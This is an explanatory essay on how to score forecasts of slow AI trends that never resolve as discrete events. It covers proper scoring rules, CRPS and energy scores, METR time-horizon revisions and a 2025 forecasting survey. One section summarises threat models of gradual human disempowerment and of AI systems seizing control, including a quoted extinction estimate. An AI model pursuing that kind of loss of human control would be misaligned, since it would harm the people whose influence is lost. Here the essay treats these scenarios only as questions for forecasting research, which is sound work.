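# Scoring forecasts of gradual AI trends that never resolve as discrete events

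## Why some forecasts about AI never resolve

Forecast scoring means comparing predictions with what later happened and giving each one a number for its accuracy. Meteorologists developed many of the methods, and psychologists, intelligence agencies and online platforms have since applied them to politics, economics and technology. These methods usually require an event that either has or has not happened by a set date. But many of the most important claims about artificial intelligence (AI) describe slow change. People predict that an ability will spread from one company to the whole economy, or that humans will gradually lose influence over their own institutions, and there may never be a day when such a prediction comes true or fails.

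### How an ordinary forecast earns a score

On Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people forecast the same questions, each question has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can enter a forecast, and a date on which the organisers expect an answer. It also has written resolution criteria, which define what counts as each answer and which Metaculus likens to a legal contract. *Resolution* means declaring a question settled, with an outcome against which to score the forecasts. For example, one question was whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate dropped below 5% before then, so the question resolved as No.

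The best-known score for a yes-or-no question comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecaster's probability, and square the result. Someone who gave 70% to an event that then happened gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had the event not happened, the score would have been 0.7² = 0.49. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately. That doubles every figure, so some work uses a scale from 0 to 2.)

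The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For the same 70% forecast, it is ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it does not. Higher is better here, although most recent statistical work treats scores as penalties to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, which a run of good forecasts can dilute, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which keeps their average at minus infinity however good their other forecasts are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments, called harsher rules of this sort "capital punishment" in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015).

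Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if the honest report is the only one that does best. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is

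q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared gap is zero only when p equals q. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a report of 90% and 0.30 for a report of 100%. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Brier had this sort of problem in mind. Under earlier schemes, weather forecasters could end up "playing the system" instead of studying the weather.

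All of this requires an outcome, as do the proper scores for forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's unemployment rate. Without an outcome, the score can't be calculated. The incentive to forecast carefully and honestly also disappears, because a forecaster who never expects to face a result faces no penalty for careless or strategic numbers.

### Four ways to end up without an outcome

Metaculus administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain too uncertain, and annul it when the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions turned out to be wrong. Nobody receives a score in either case. Claims about gradual change probably seldom become Metaculus questions at all, since moderators select for questions with definite answers. The site's guidance gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question.

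Some forecasts never resolve because the change they predict has no natural boundary. Suppose someone predicts that AI will take over corporate decision-making, and statisticians measure the fraction of major decisions that firms leave to AI systems each year. That fraction could climb from 5% to 20% to 60% while the forecaster and a critic accepted the figures but still disagreed about whether the takeover had occurred, because nothing distinctive happens between 49% and 50%. People can agree on a threshold. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reminded Tetlock's seminar that NASA had done this for the maturity of technologies, replacing vague descriptions with a scale of "readiness levels" that runs from a laboratory demonstration to use on a mission. But a forecaster who never accepted the threshold can dismiss a miss.

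Other forecasts never resolve because nobody agrees how to measure the outcome. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that reviewed old long-range forecasts, could not tell from the wording whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. One workaround is to name a judge in advance and forecast the judge's verdict, but this is expensive and makes the forecast partly about the judge's psychology.

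Some forecasts resolve too far in the future to be useful now. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) uses the example of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Even if that question has workable criteria, no one making decisions now can wait for the answer. Researchers also have little experience with scoring such long-range forecasts. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's winning team in a US intelligence tournament, ran for one to six months. When Tetlock published an earlier study in 2005, only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due and none of its 25-year ones. Resolution criteria can also become unusable during a long wait. The Effective Altruism Forum post *types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that relies on a media outlet which then ceases to exist. A catastrophe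 might also leave nobody to score the forecasts, in which case people who predicted it could be scored only if they were wrong.

Finally, a forecast may depend on a condition that never holds. Someone might say that if governments tax AI revenues heavily from 2028, wages will still make up half of national income in 2035. If no government does so, the forecast can't be checked. Metaculus lets people forecast a question twice, once assuming that an earlier question resolves Yes and once assuming that it resolves No, and administrators must annul one of the two. Karger and colleagues propose a deliberately hypothetical condition. To estimate what a policy would do, they would ask forecasters to imagine that it is adopted immediately, so that forecasters don't have to guess at the politics. They concede that such claims "can never be objectively resolved".

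Distant resolution dates and unmet conditions affect forecasts of sudden events and forecasts of trends equally. The lack of an agreed cut-off or an agreed measure is a particular problem for forecasts of gradual change, and each needs a different fix. Better data would not resolve the prediction about corporate decisions, because it lacks a cut-off. For "high-IQ", someone would have to decide what to measure before a cut-off could help.

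### Two running examples

*Capability diffusion* is the spread of an AI capability after it first appears. The term can refer to spread from the developer that first achieved the capability to other developers, including those who publish models for anyone to download. It can also refer to spread through the economy, as firms, public agencies and households come to rely on the capability. These two kinds of spread can happen at very different speeds. For example, rivals might match a model within months, while hospitals might take a decade to change how they work.

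A capability's spread among developers is easier to measure than its spread through the economy, because anyone can run the same test on two models and count the months between them. Neither kind of spread has a clear point at which the capability has "spread". Measures of spread through the economy also depend on what counts as use. A firm where one employee tries a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI are both users in some sense, so adoption can look nearly complete or barely begun depending on the definition a survey uses.

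*Gradual disempowerment* is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), which argues that these systems now serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer the systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since states need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and even a dictator needs human guards who could refuse an order. If AI can do this work more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use it, and both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when companies turn economic power into political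 influence. Eventually humans can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, which the paper describes as an existential catastrophe.

Older accounts of AI catastrophe generally name an event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, describes the conventional picture as one in which AI systems rapidly seize control, and a question writer could at least begin to define that event. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans can lose control through many small shifts, each a sensible local decision, without a seizure of control, a sudden jump in capability or a plot among AI systems.

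Disempowerment can also look like success. In relative disempowerment, people may keep their wealth or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Output rises, crime falls and elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them. Someone waiting for an alarming headline might wait a long time. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy, would be easier to recognise, but by then the finding would be of little use.

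The authors write that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" for judging how well they serve people, and they list the thresholds beyond which human influence fails among the questions still open. Several attempts at measurement exist, but the thesis still lacks a boundary and an agreed measure.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a related account in which gradual loss of control has no "single defining event" as its cause, but damage builds up until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. A forecast based on this account could resolve, but only when the catastrophe occurs. The same problem affects a dated estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. Critch put an additional 50% on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that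 probability falling between 2030 and 2040 and the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Only the extinction has a clear criterion. The ceding of control, which one would want to detect early, has a ten-year range but no test for whether it has happened.

### Vague forecasts and undated patterns

Some forecasts of gradual change, but not all, never resolve because they are too vague. "AI might erode human influence" rules out almost nothing, since "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*. No method can score a statement like that, so the forecaster has to replace it with a more specific one.

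Other forecasts describe the shape of a change fairly precisely but give no end date. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which AI gradually takes over every task that people do. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Even without dates, this prediction would be wrong if wages fell from the outset or kept rising until the last task was automated.

A forecast that wages will rise for a while and then stop rising is hard to test early on, because rising wages also fit the view that they will rise forever. If the forecast has no end date, a forecaster in difficulty can always use what Tetlock and colleagues call the off-on-timing defence and say that the event will happen eventually. To rule out that defence without waiting for the end, someone has to specify how fast the pattern should unfold or compare it with a rival pattern to see which has fit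 the data better so far.

### The rigor-relevance trade-off

The obvious alternative is to replace the gradual claim with a question that will resolve. Tetlock's tournaments used such questions. Between 2011 and 2013, the US intelligence community asked competing research teams more than 200 of them, on matters such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea, and scored the answers with Brier's rule. The method worked, but critics could dismiss the questions as trivia.

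In the 2015 seminar, Tetlock described the difficulty as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Fewer of the things policymakers want to know can be learned from questions that people can settle within a set time and without argument, a tendency called the *rigor-relevance trade-off*. His examples of what policymakers care about were the stability of the Eurozone and Vladimir Putin's intentions, neither of which anyone could enter in a tournament. Questions about Spanish bond yields resolve cleanly, but you can learn little from the yields alone about whether the Eurozone will survive. Karger and colleagues later listed the trade-off first among ten challenges for forecasting existential risk.

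Question writers can work against this tendency. Tetlock proposed clusters of small questions that each provide a little evidence about a large one, though the political scientist Margaret Levi immediately objected that the small questions might not add up to the large one.

Her worry applies to AI with little change. Workers' pay has made up around 60% of US output for more than a century, and a question about the figure for 2035 would resolve without much dispute. A steep fall would be important news. But Kulveit and colleagues allow that people could live comfortably on investments or state payments after their labour had lost its value, while their influence over economic decisions shrank. The figure could be the same in a society where people had stopped working but still ran things, so it would not show whether people had kept control.

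## Scoring thresholds, distributions and whole paths

Most measurements relevant to a gradual change are numbers, such as workers' share of US output in 2035. Question writers usually turn such a number into a yes-or-no question by asking whether it will be above a chosen threshold by a chosen date. Forecasters then give a single probability, and anyone can calculate a Brier or logarithmic score once the figure is published. This method loses most of the information in the trend.

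### Cutting a trend at a threshold

Suppose the question is whether at least 50% of US firms will be using AI at the end of 2030, under some agreed definition of use, and a forecaster gives this a 70% probability. If the figure turns out to be 49%, the Brier score is 0.7² = 0.49. If it is 12%, the score is the same, although the forecaster had a roughly accurate picture of the economy in the first case and a badly wrong one in the second. At 51%, the score improves to 0.09, so a difference of two percentage points from the first case, which could easily be sampling error in the survey of firms, changes the score by 0.40.

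The forecast loses information too. One person might think adoption will either stall at 45% or creep up to 55%, while another might think it will either collapse to 5% or reach 95%. If both give a 70% chance of passing the threshold, they will get the same score whatever happens.

A badly placed threshold makes a question less useful. *Best practices for question writing*, an undated online guide to technical forecasting questions, gives the example of whether world investment in AI research would be below $100 trillion in 2020, which everyone knew it would be. A threshold between $30 billion and $100 billion might have divided people. The guide also warns against asking when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs, because a few odd jobs may be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons, and the answer could then be very different from the answer for 99.999%. With a slow trend, the question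 writer has to guess years in advance where the interesting range will be.

Even with a well-placed threshold, a question can resolve in a way that fits its wording but not its intent. The Good Judgment Project once asked about deadly incidents in the South China Sea, where several countries have rival claims. In the guide's version of that question, a warship that accidentally ran over a fishing boat would produce a Yes, even though the accident had nothing to do with the rivalry. The opposite happened on the betting exchange Tradesports, which ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to comment on intelligence matters, so the contract resolved as No.

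A subtler problem is that the answer can depend on an uninteresting factor. The guide gives a hypothetical question about when an AI system without hand-written knowledge of Angry Birds will play it better than any human. Few people were entering the annual competition, and results had been getting worse. A good forecaster would therefore mostly have been estimating whether anyone competent would try, even though the question appears to be about how quickly machines are learning to reason about physical objects.

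### Slow changes over 25 years

Threshold questions have still produced some evidence that people can forecast slow changes decades ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgments that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 against what had happened by 2022. They called a variable "slow-motion" if between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. The two variables that qualified were whether countries openly became nuclear powers and whether their borders changed.

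Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. Each group judged 21 potential nuclear powers, one of them a catch-all for terrorist and similar groups. For each, they gave the probability that it would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country.

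The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One gave every change a probability of zero. The other gave every case the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecaster or rule | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
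| Nuclear status: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear status: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Borders: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Proliferation specialists did no better than a forecast of "no change" over five years, but clearly better over ten and 25. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% among non-specialists, so they weren't simply more alarmed than everyone else. When they gave probabilities above 50%, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and non-specialists 45%.

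Specialists in borders had no such advantage, and errors on borders grew about two and a half times as fast as forecasts looked further ahead. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues consider is that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what makes a region secede.

There is less evidence on proliferation than the table suggests. Only ten of the 126 combinations of candidate, starting year and horizon resolved as Yes, all of them for India, Pakistan or North Korea. Five of the ten come from Pakistan's 1998 tests, which fell inside five overlapping windows, so a specialist who was right about Pakistan earned credit for it several times. The researchers also admit that they chose questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that their answer scale was too coarse. It moved in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all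 answers were zero.

Iran was a real near miss in their study. It had not tested a nuclear weapon by 2022, so it counted as a zero, like Sweden, although many experts thought it was close to having one. A forecaster who gave Iran a high probability in 1997 received the same penalty as one who did so for Sweden. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, the specialists' advantage grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, so this near miss didn't affect the main finding. The border results were more sensitive. Reversing the verdict on one disputed case, the China-India border, raised the average 25-year score from 0.15 to 0.17.

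Nuclear status also has a natural threshold, since a test explosion is hard to confuse with a very advanced programme, whereas firms' use of AI has no natural threshold at 50% or any other figure. Success with slow changes that end in a distinct event therefore only modestly supports setting an arbitrary threshold on a smooth trend.

### Using every threshold at once

If one threshold loses too much, the question writer can use several. Forecasters could give probabilities for 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% adoption, and the Brier scores could go into an average. Taken to the limit, with a threshold at every possible value, this becomes the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be x or less, and let y be the actual outcome. Then

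CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be x or less?", and the integral adds these scores up. Honest reporting minimises the expected penalty at every threshold, so it minimises the total too, and the CRPS is proper. The result is in the same units as the outcome.

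Take the forecaster who gave 70% to adoption of at least half, and suppose that they had in mind a 30% chance of 40% adoption and a 70% chance of 60% adoption. If the outcome is 49%, F is 0.3 on the nine points between 40 and 49, which contributes 9 × 0.3² = 0.81. On the eleven points between 49 and 60, F is still 0.3 but should have been 1, which contributes 11 × 0.7² = 5.39. The total is 6.2 percentage points. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives:

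| Actual adoption | Brier score for "at least 50%" | CRPS (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.09 | 5.4 |
| 49% | 0.49 | 6.2 |
| 12% | 0.49 | 37.8 |

The two near-identical outcomes now have similar scores, and the wide miss costs six times as much as the near one.

There is an equivalent formula that is often easier to use:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over draws. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, so it measures how spread out the forecast is. For an outcome of 49%, the first term is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 11 = 10.4. Two draws differ by 20 points with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the second term is ½ × 8.4 = 4.2, and the score is 6.2 as before.

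The formulas agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them. At a threshold below y, a draw X lands on the opposite side of the threshold from y with probability F, and two independent draws land on opposite sides of it with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half of the second probability from the first leaves F², which is the Brier penalty at that threshold. At a threshold above y, the same calculation gives (1 − F)².

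Without the second term, the score would encourage false precision, because a forecaster could reduce E|X − y| on average by putting all their probability on their median, even if they were very unsure. The second term gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, but the score still penalizes vagueness. Someone who thought every figure from 0 to 100% equally likely would score 8.3 if adoption came out at 49%, worse than the forecaster in the example. At 12%, the vague forecast would score 22.8, better than the confident one. When a forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is just the absolute error, so point forecasts and full distributions can be compared on the same scale.

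### Why the dates need to go together

A forecast of a gradual change can be scored by collecting a distribution for each year and averaging their CRPS values. That average depends only on how well the forecaster did at each date separately, so it doesn't measure what they thought about how the value at one date relates to the value at the next.

Kulveit and colleagues' model, in which wages rise and then collapse, is a prediction about this connection between dates. Suppose real wages stand at 100 today, and two forecasters agree that wages are equally likely to be 90 or 110 in 2035, and equally likely to be 90 or 110 in 2045. Anna expects the first change to persist, so wages will be 110 at both dates or 90 at both. Ben expects a reversal, so wages will be 110 and then 90, or 90 and then 110. Wages then reach 110 in 2035 and fall to 90 in 2045. Ben gave this path a 50% chance, while Anna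 ruled it out. But both forecasters get a CRPS of 10 − 5 = 5 at each date, and so the same average of 5.

The *energy score* fixes this by treating a whole path as one point in space, with a coordinate for each date. It has the same form as the second formula for the CRPS, with straight-line distance in place of the difference between two numbers:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Both of Anna's paths are 20 away from what happened, so her first term is 20. Her two paths are √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28.3 apart, and two random draws differ half the time, so the average distance between draws is 14.1. The second term is half of that, about 7.1, which makes her energy score 12.9. Ben has the same second term, but one of his paths is right and the other is 28.3 away, so his first term is 14.1 and his score is 7.1. A third forecaster who treated the two dates as unrelated, with all four combinations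 equally likely, would score 8.5. For a single date, the energy score is the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery showed that it is strictly proper for whole paths too.

However, it is not very sensitive to the connection between dates. The third forecaster, who ignored the connection, scored only 1.5 points worse than Ben. If Ben had been right about the reversal but had placed wages ten points too high at both dates, his score would have been 15.8, worse than Anna's. So a forecaster who understands the shape of a change but misjudges its level can score worse than one who gets the shape wrong. Anyone who cares mainly about the shape would have to score it separately, for example by asking for a distribution over the change between 2035 and 2045.

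The energy score also requires forecasters to supply complete paths, so in practice they probably need a statistical model that can generate a few hundred. A separate distribution for each year isn't enough, since Anna's and Ben's are identical. The dates with the largest swings also dominate the distance, which is a particular problem when the trend is exponential.

### Scoring growth on a log scale

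One exponential trend is the *time horizon*, a measure of AI ability from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

Suppose a forecaster starts from a horizon of 5 hours and expects it to double every six months, but it doubles every four. After one year the forecast is 20 hours and the outcome is 40. After two years the forecast is 80 and the outcome is 320. The error has grown from 20 hours to 240, though the forecaster made only one mistake, about the rate of growth. If a score averaged these two errors, the second would account for more than nine-tenths of the penalty.

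Taking logarithms before scoring solves this. If the true value after t years is y₀ × 2^(gt) and the forecast uses a growth rate of ĝ instead of g, then

log₂(forecast) − log₂(outcome) = (ĝ − g) × t.

In the example, the forecaster expected two doublings a year and three occurred, so the error is one doubling after one year and two after two years. Dividing the error by the time elapsed gives one doubling a year in both cases, which is the gap between the expected and actual growth rates. In practice the match is only approximate, because growth is never perfectly steady and the starting value may also be wrong. With natural logarithms, small errors can be read as percentages, so a forecast that is 5% too high has an error of about 0.05.

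People who follow the series already tend to think in growth rates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited an argument for very fast progress, under which the horizon might have reached 8 hours by August 2025. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year (about 2.7 doublings a year), compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically (about 1.7 a year). Progress had sped up, but less than the argument implied.

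A real forecast shows how the log scale and the CRPS combine. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. As Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts, the median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. On a log scale this is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.84 doublings. For a bell curve, the CRPS is

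σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where z is the error of the median divided by σ, and φ and Φ are the height of the standard bell curve at z and the area to its left. An outcome of 12 hours and one of 48 hours would both score 0.62 doublings, since one is half the median and the other is twice the median. In hours, the second miss would look twice as bad as the first. An outcome of 100 hours would score 1.59.

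A log scale keeps the score proper, because it only relabels the outcomes. But it treats equal ratios as equally important, which is doubtful for time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A log scale also can't represent zero, and it suits percentages poorly near 100%, where growth has to level off in an S-shaped curve.

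### When the measurement changes

All these scores treat the outcome as a known number, and METR's series shows how much can go wrong with that assumption. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of a task. It then runs an AI model on each task several times, fits a curve of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For some tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate.

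During 2026 METR revised almost every part of this. At the start of the year it moved to a new version with a larger set of tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the change, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and estimated much faster progress than its previous figure of a doubling every seven months. It also revised old estimates, lowering the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from about 9 minutes to about 4. In February METR gave the model Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14.5 hours, but in March it corrected a statistical mistake and the figure dropped to about 12. A question about whether any model would reach 14 hours by the end of February would have resolved as Yes and looked wrong a few days later.

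In May METR added a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tasks were no longer hard enough for the models. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a set with much longer tasks than before. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update also included tasks that need human judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to grade, and the staff found none of them useful.

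By March, Cotra considered the January median of 24 hours much too low and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. If METR's last reading of the year were 27 hours, the January forecast would look very close and would score 0.21 doublings. But that reading would come from a different set of tasks, and the set in use when Cotra made the forecast can't give a reliable reading that high. The result therefore wouldn't show that the January forecast was better than the March one.

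Even a single measurement on a fixed set of tasks can be as uncertain as a forecast. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's January forecast for models up to a year away, read as a bell curve, had a 95% range of roughly 8 to 75 hours, which is slightly narrower in proportional terms.

This sort of uncertainty puts a floor under the score. Suppose that measurement leaves a range of possible true values, described by a distribution G. Averaged over that range, the CRPS of a forecast F is

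∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx,

which splits in the same way as the expected Brier score. No forecaster can reduce the second term. For the interval around Claude Opus 4.6, treated roughly as a bell curve on a log scale, it comes to about half a doubling. Two good forecasters could easily differ by less than that.

Measurement error affects estimated growth rates less than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the series to include uncertainty about the human times. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out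 when one horizon is divided by another. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would create a bias that doesn't cancel.

This suggests scoring the growth between two readings from the same version of the series instead of the final level. Question writers would also have to state which version counts and whether a later correction can reopen the question. METR would need to keep running the old tasks alongside the new ones, which is only useful while the old tasks are hard enough.

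Careful wording can't fix every problem. Cotra suspects that time horizons may break down as a concept for tasks that take weeks, because people can divide such work into parts, and the time one person would need is no longer a natural measure of difficulty. METR's series may also measure the wrong thing, so a forecaster could predict it perfectly and still have a poor idea of how much work AI was doing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% reliability with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a different index, but only an enormous error in that conversion would close the gap.

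### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A survey by the AI Digest, an online publication, combined many of these methods and problems. It collected 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had found the survey through X or the AI Digest's newsletter. Respondents tended to expect fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

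Five questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and between a third and two-fifths gave a usable one.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
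| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a human expert. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the median for Cybench was 20 points too low. Based on a few dozen explanations from respondents, Epoch AI suspects that some judged the tasks hard without looking at how fast scores were already rising. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because an AI that is good at these tasks might also be good at real cyberattacks.

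Several of the other results look less reliable on closer inspection. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best scores on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24% and on SWE-Bench from 55% to 71.7%. People who answered the FrontierMath question before o3 were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so the near-perfect median was partly luck. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own testing, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's, which tends to give lower scores. The RE-Bench outcome is based on one model's performance on five of the seven problems, and newer models might have done better.

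OSWorld changed while the forecasts were open. A major update in July altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which increased the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to about 13.

The survey also had threshold questions, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its published rating of its models' danger in four areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April, so nobody received a score for that forecast.

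Respondents did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion, an error of 0.93 doublings. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would still give only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

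They also overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The miss is small in percentage points, about 1.4, but on a log scale it is 1.7 doublings, nearly twice the miss on revenue. Which measure is fairer depends on whether it matters more that concern stayed low, as almost everyone expected, or that it grew much less than they expected.

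The survey's organisers hoped to track the view that AI will take over AI research and progress will speed up sharply. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 made bolder forecasts on at least some benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups' forecasting scores on the benchmarks did not differ significantly. Even a large difference would not have settled whether that view was right, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise very quickly and still think human-level machines are decades away if they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

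## Trend departure: scoring surprise against past data

The errors in the AI Digest survey came in percentage points, dollars and doublings, so they couldn't be averaged directly. They also don't show how hard each question was. A forecaster can do well on a steady trend just by extending the line, while the same error on an erratic trend might take skill to achieve. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a measure called *trend departure* that addresses both problems. It is a trend's forecast or observed value minus the value extrapolated from past data, all divided by the width of the extrapolation's 95% interval.

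### From a scenario to a number

CSET used the measure on Foretell, a forecasting platform with about 1,000 registered members, mostly graduate students. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes the method as a simplified version of Tetlock's clusters of small questions.

They began with three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions between the US and China rise while the AI industry booms, so economic and security goals often conflict. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease, the industry booms and technology companies hire remote staff around the world. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise in a weak economy and AI companies come to rely on defence money. After consulting experts, they left out a fourth combination because they considered it unlikely that tensions would ease while the industry declined.

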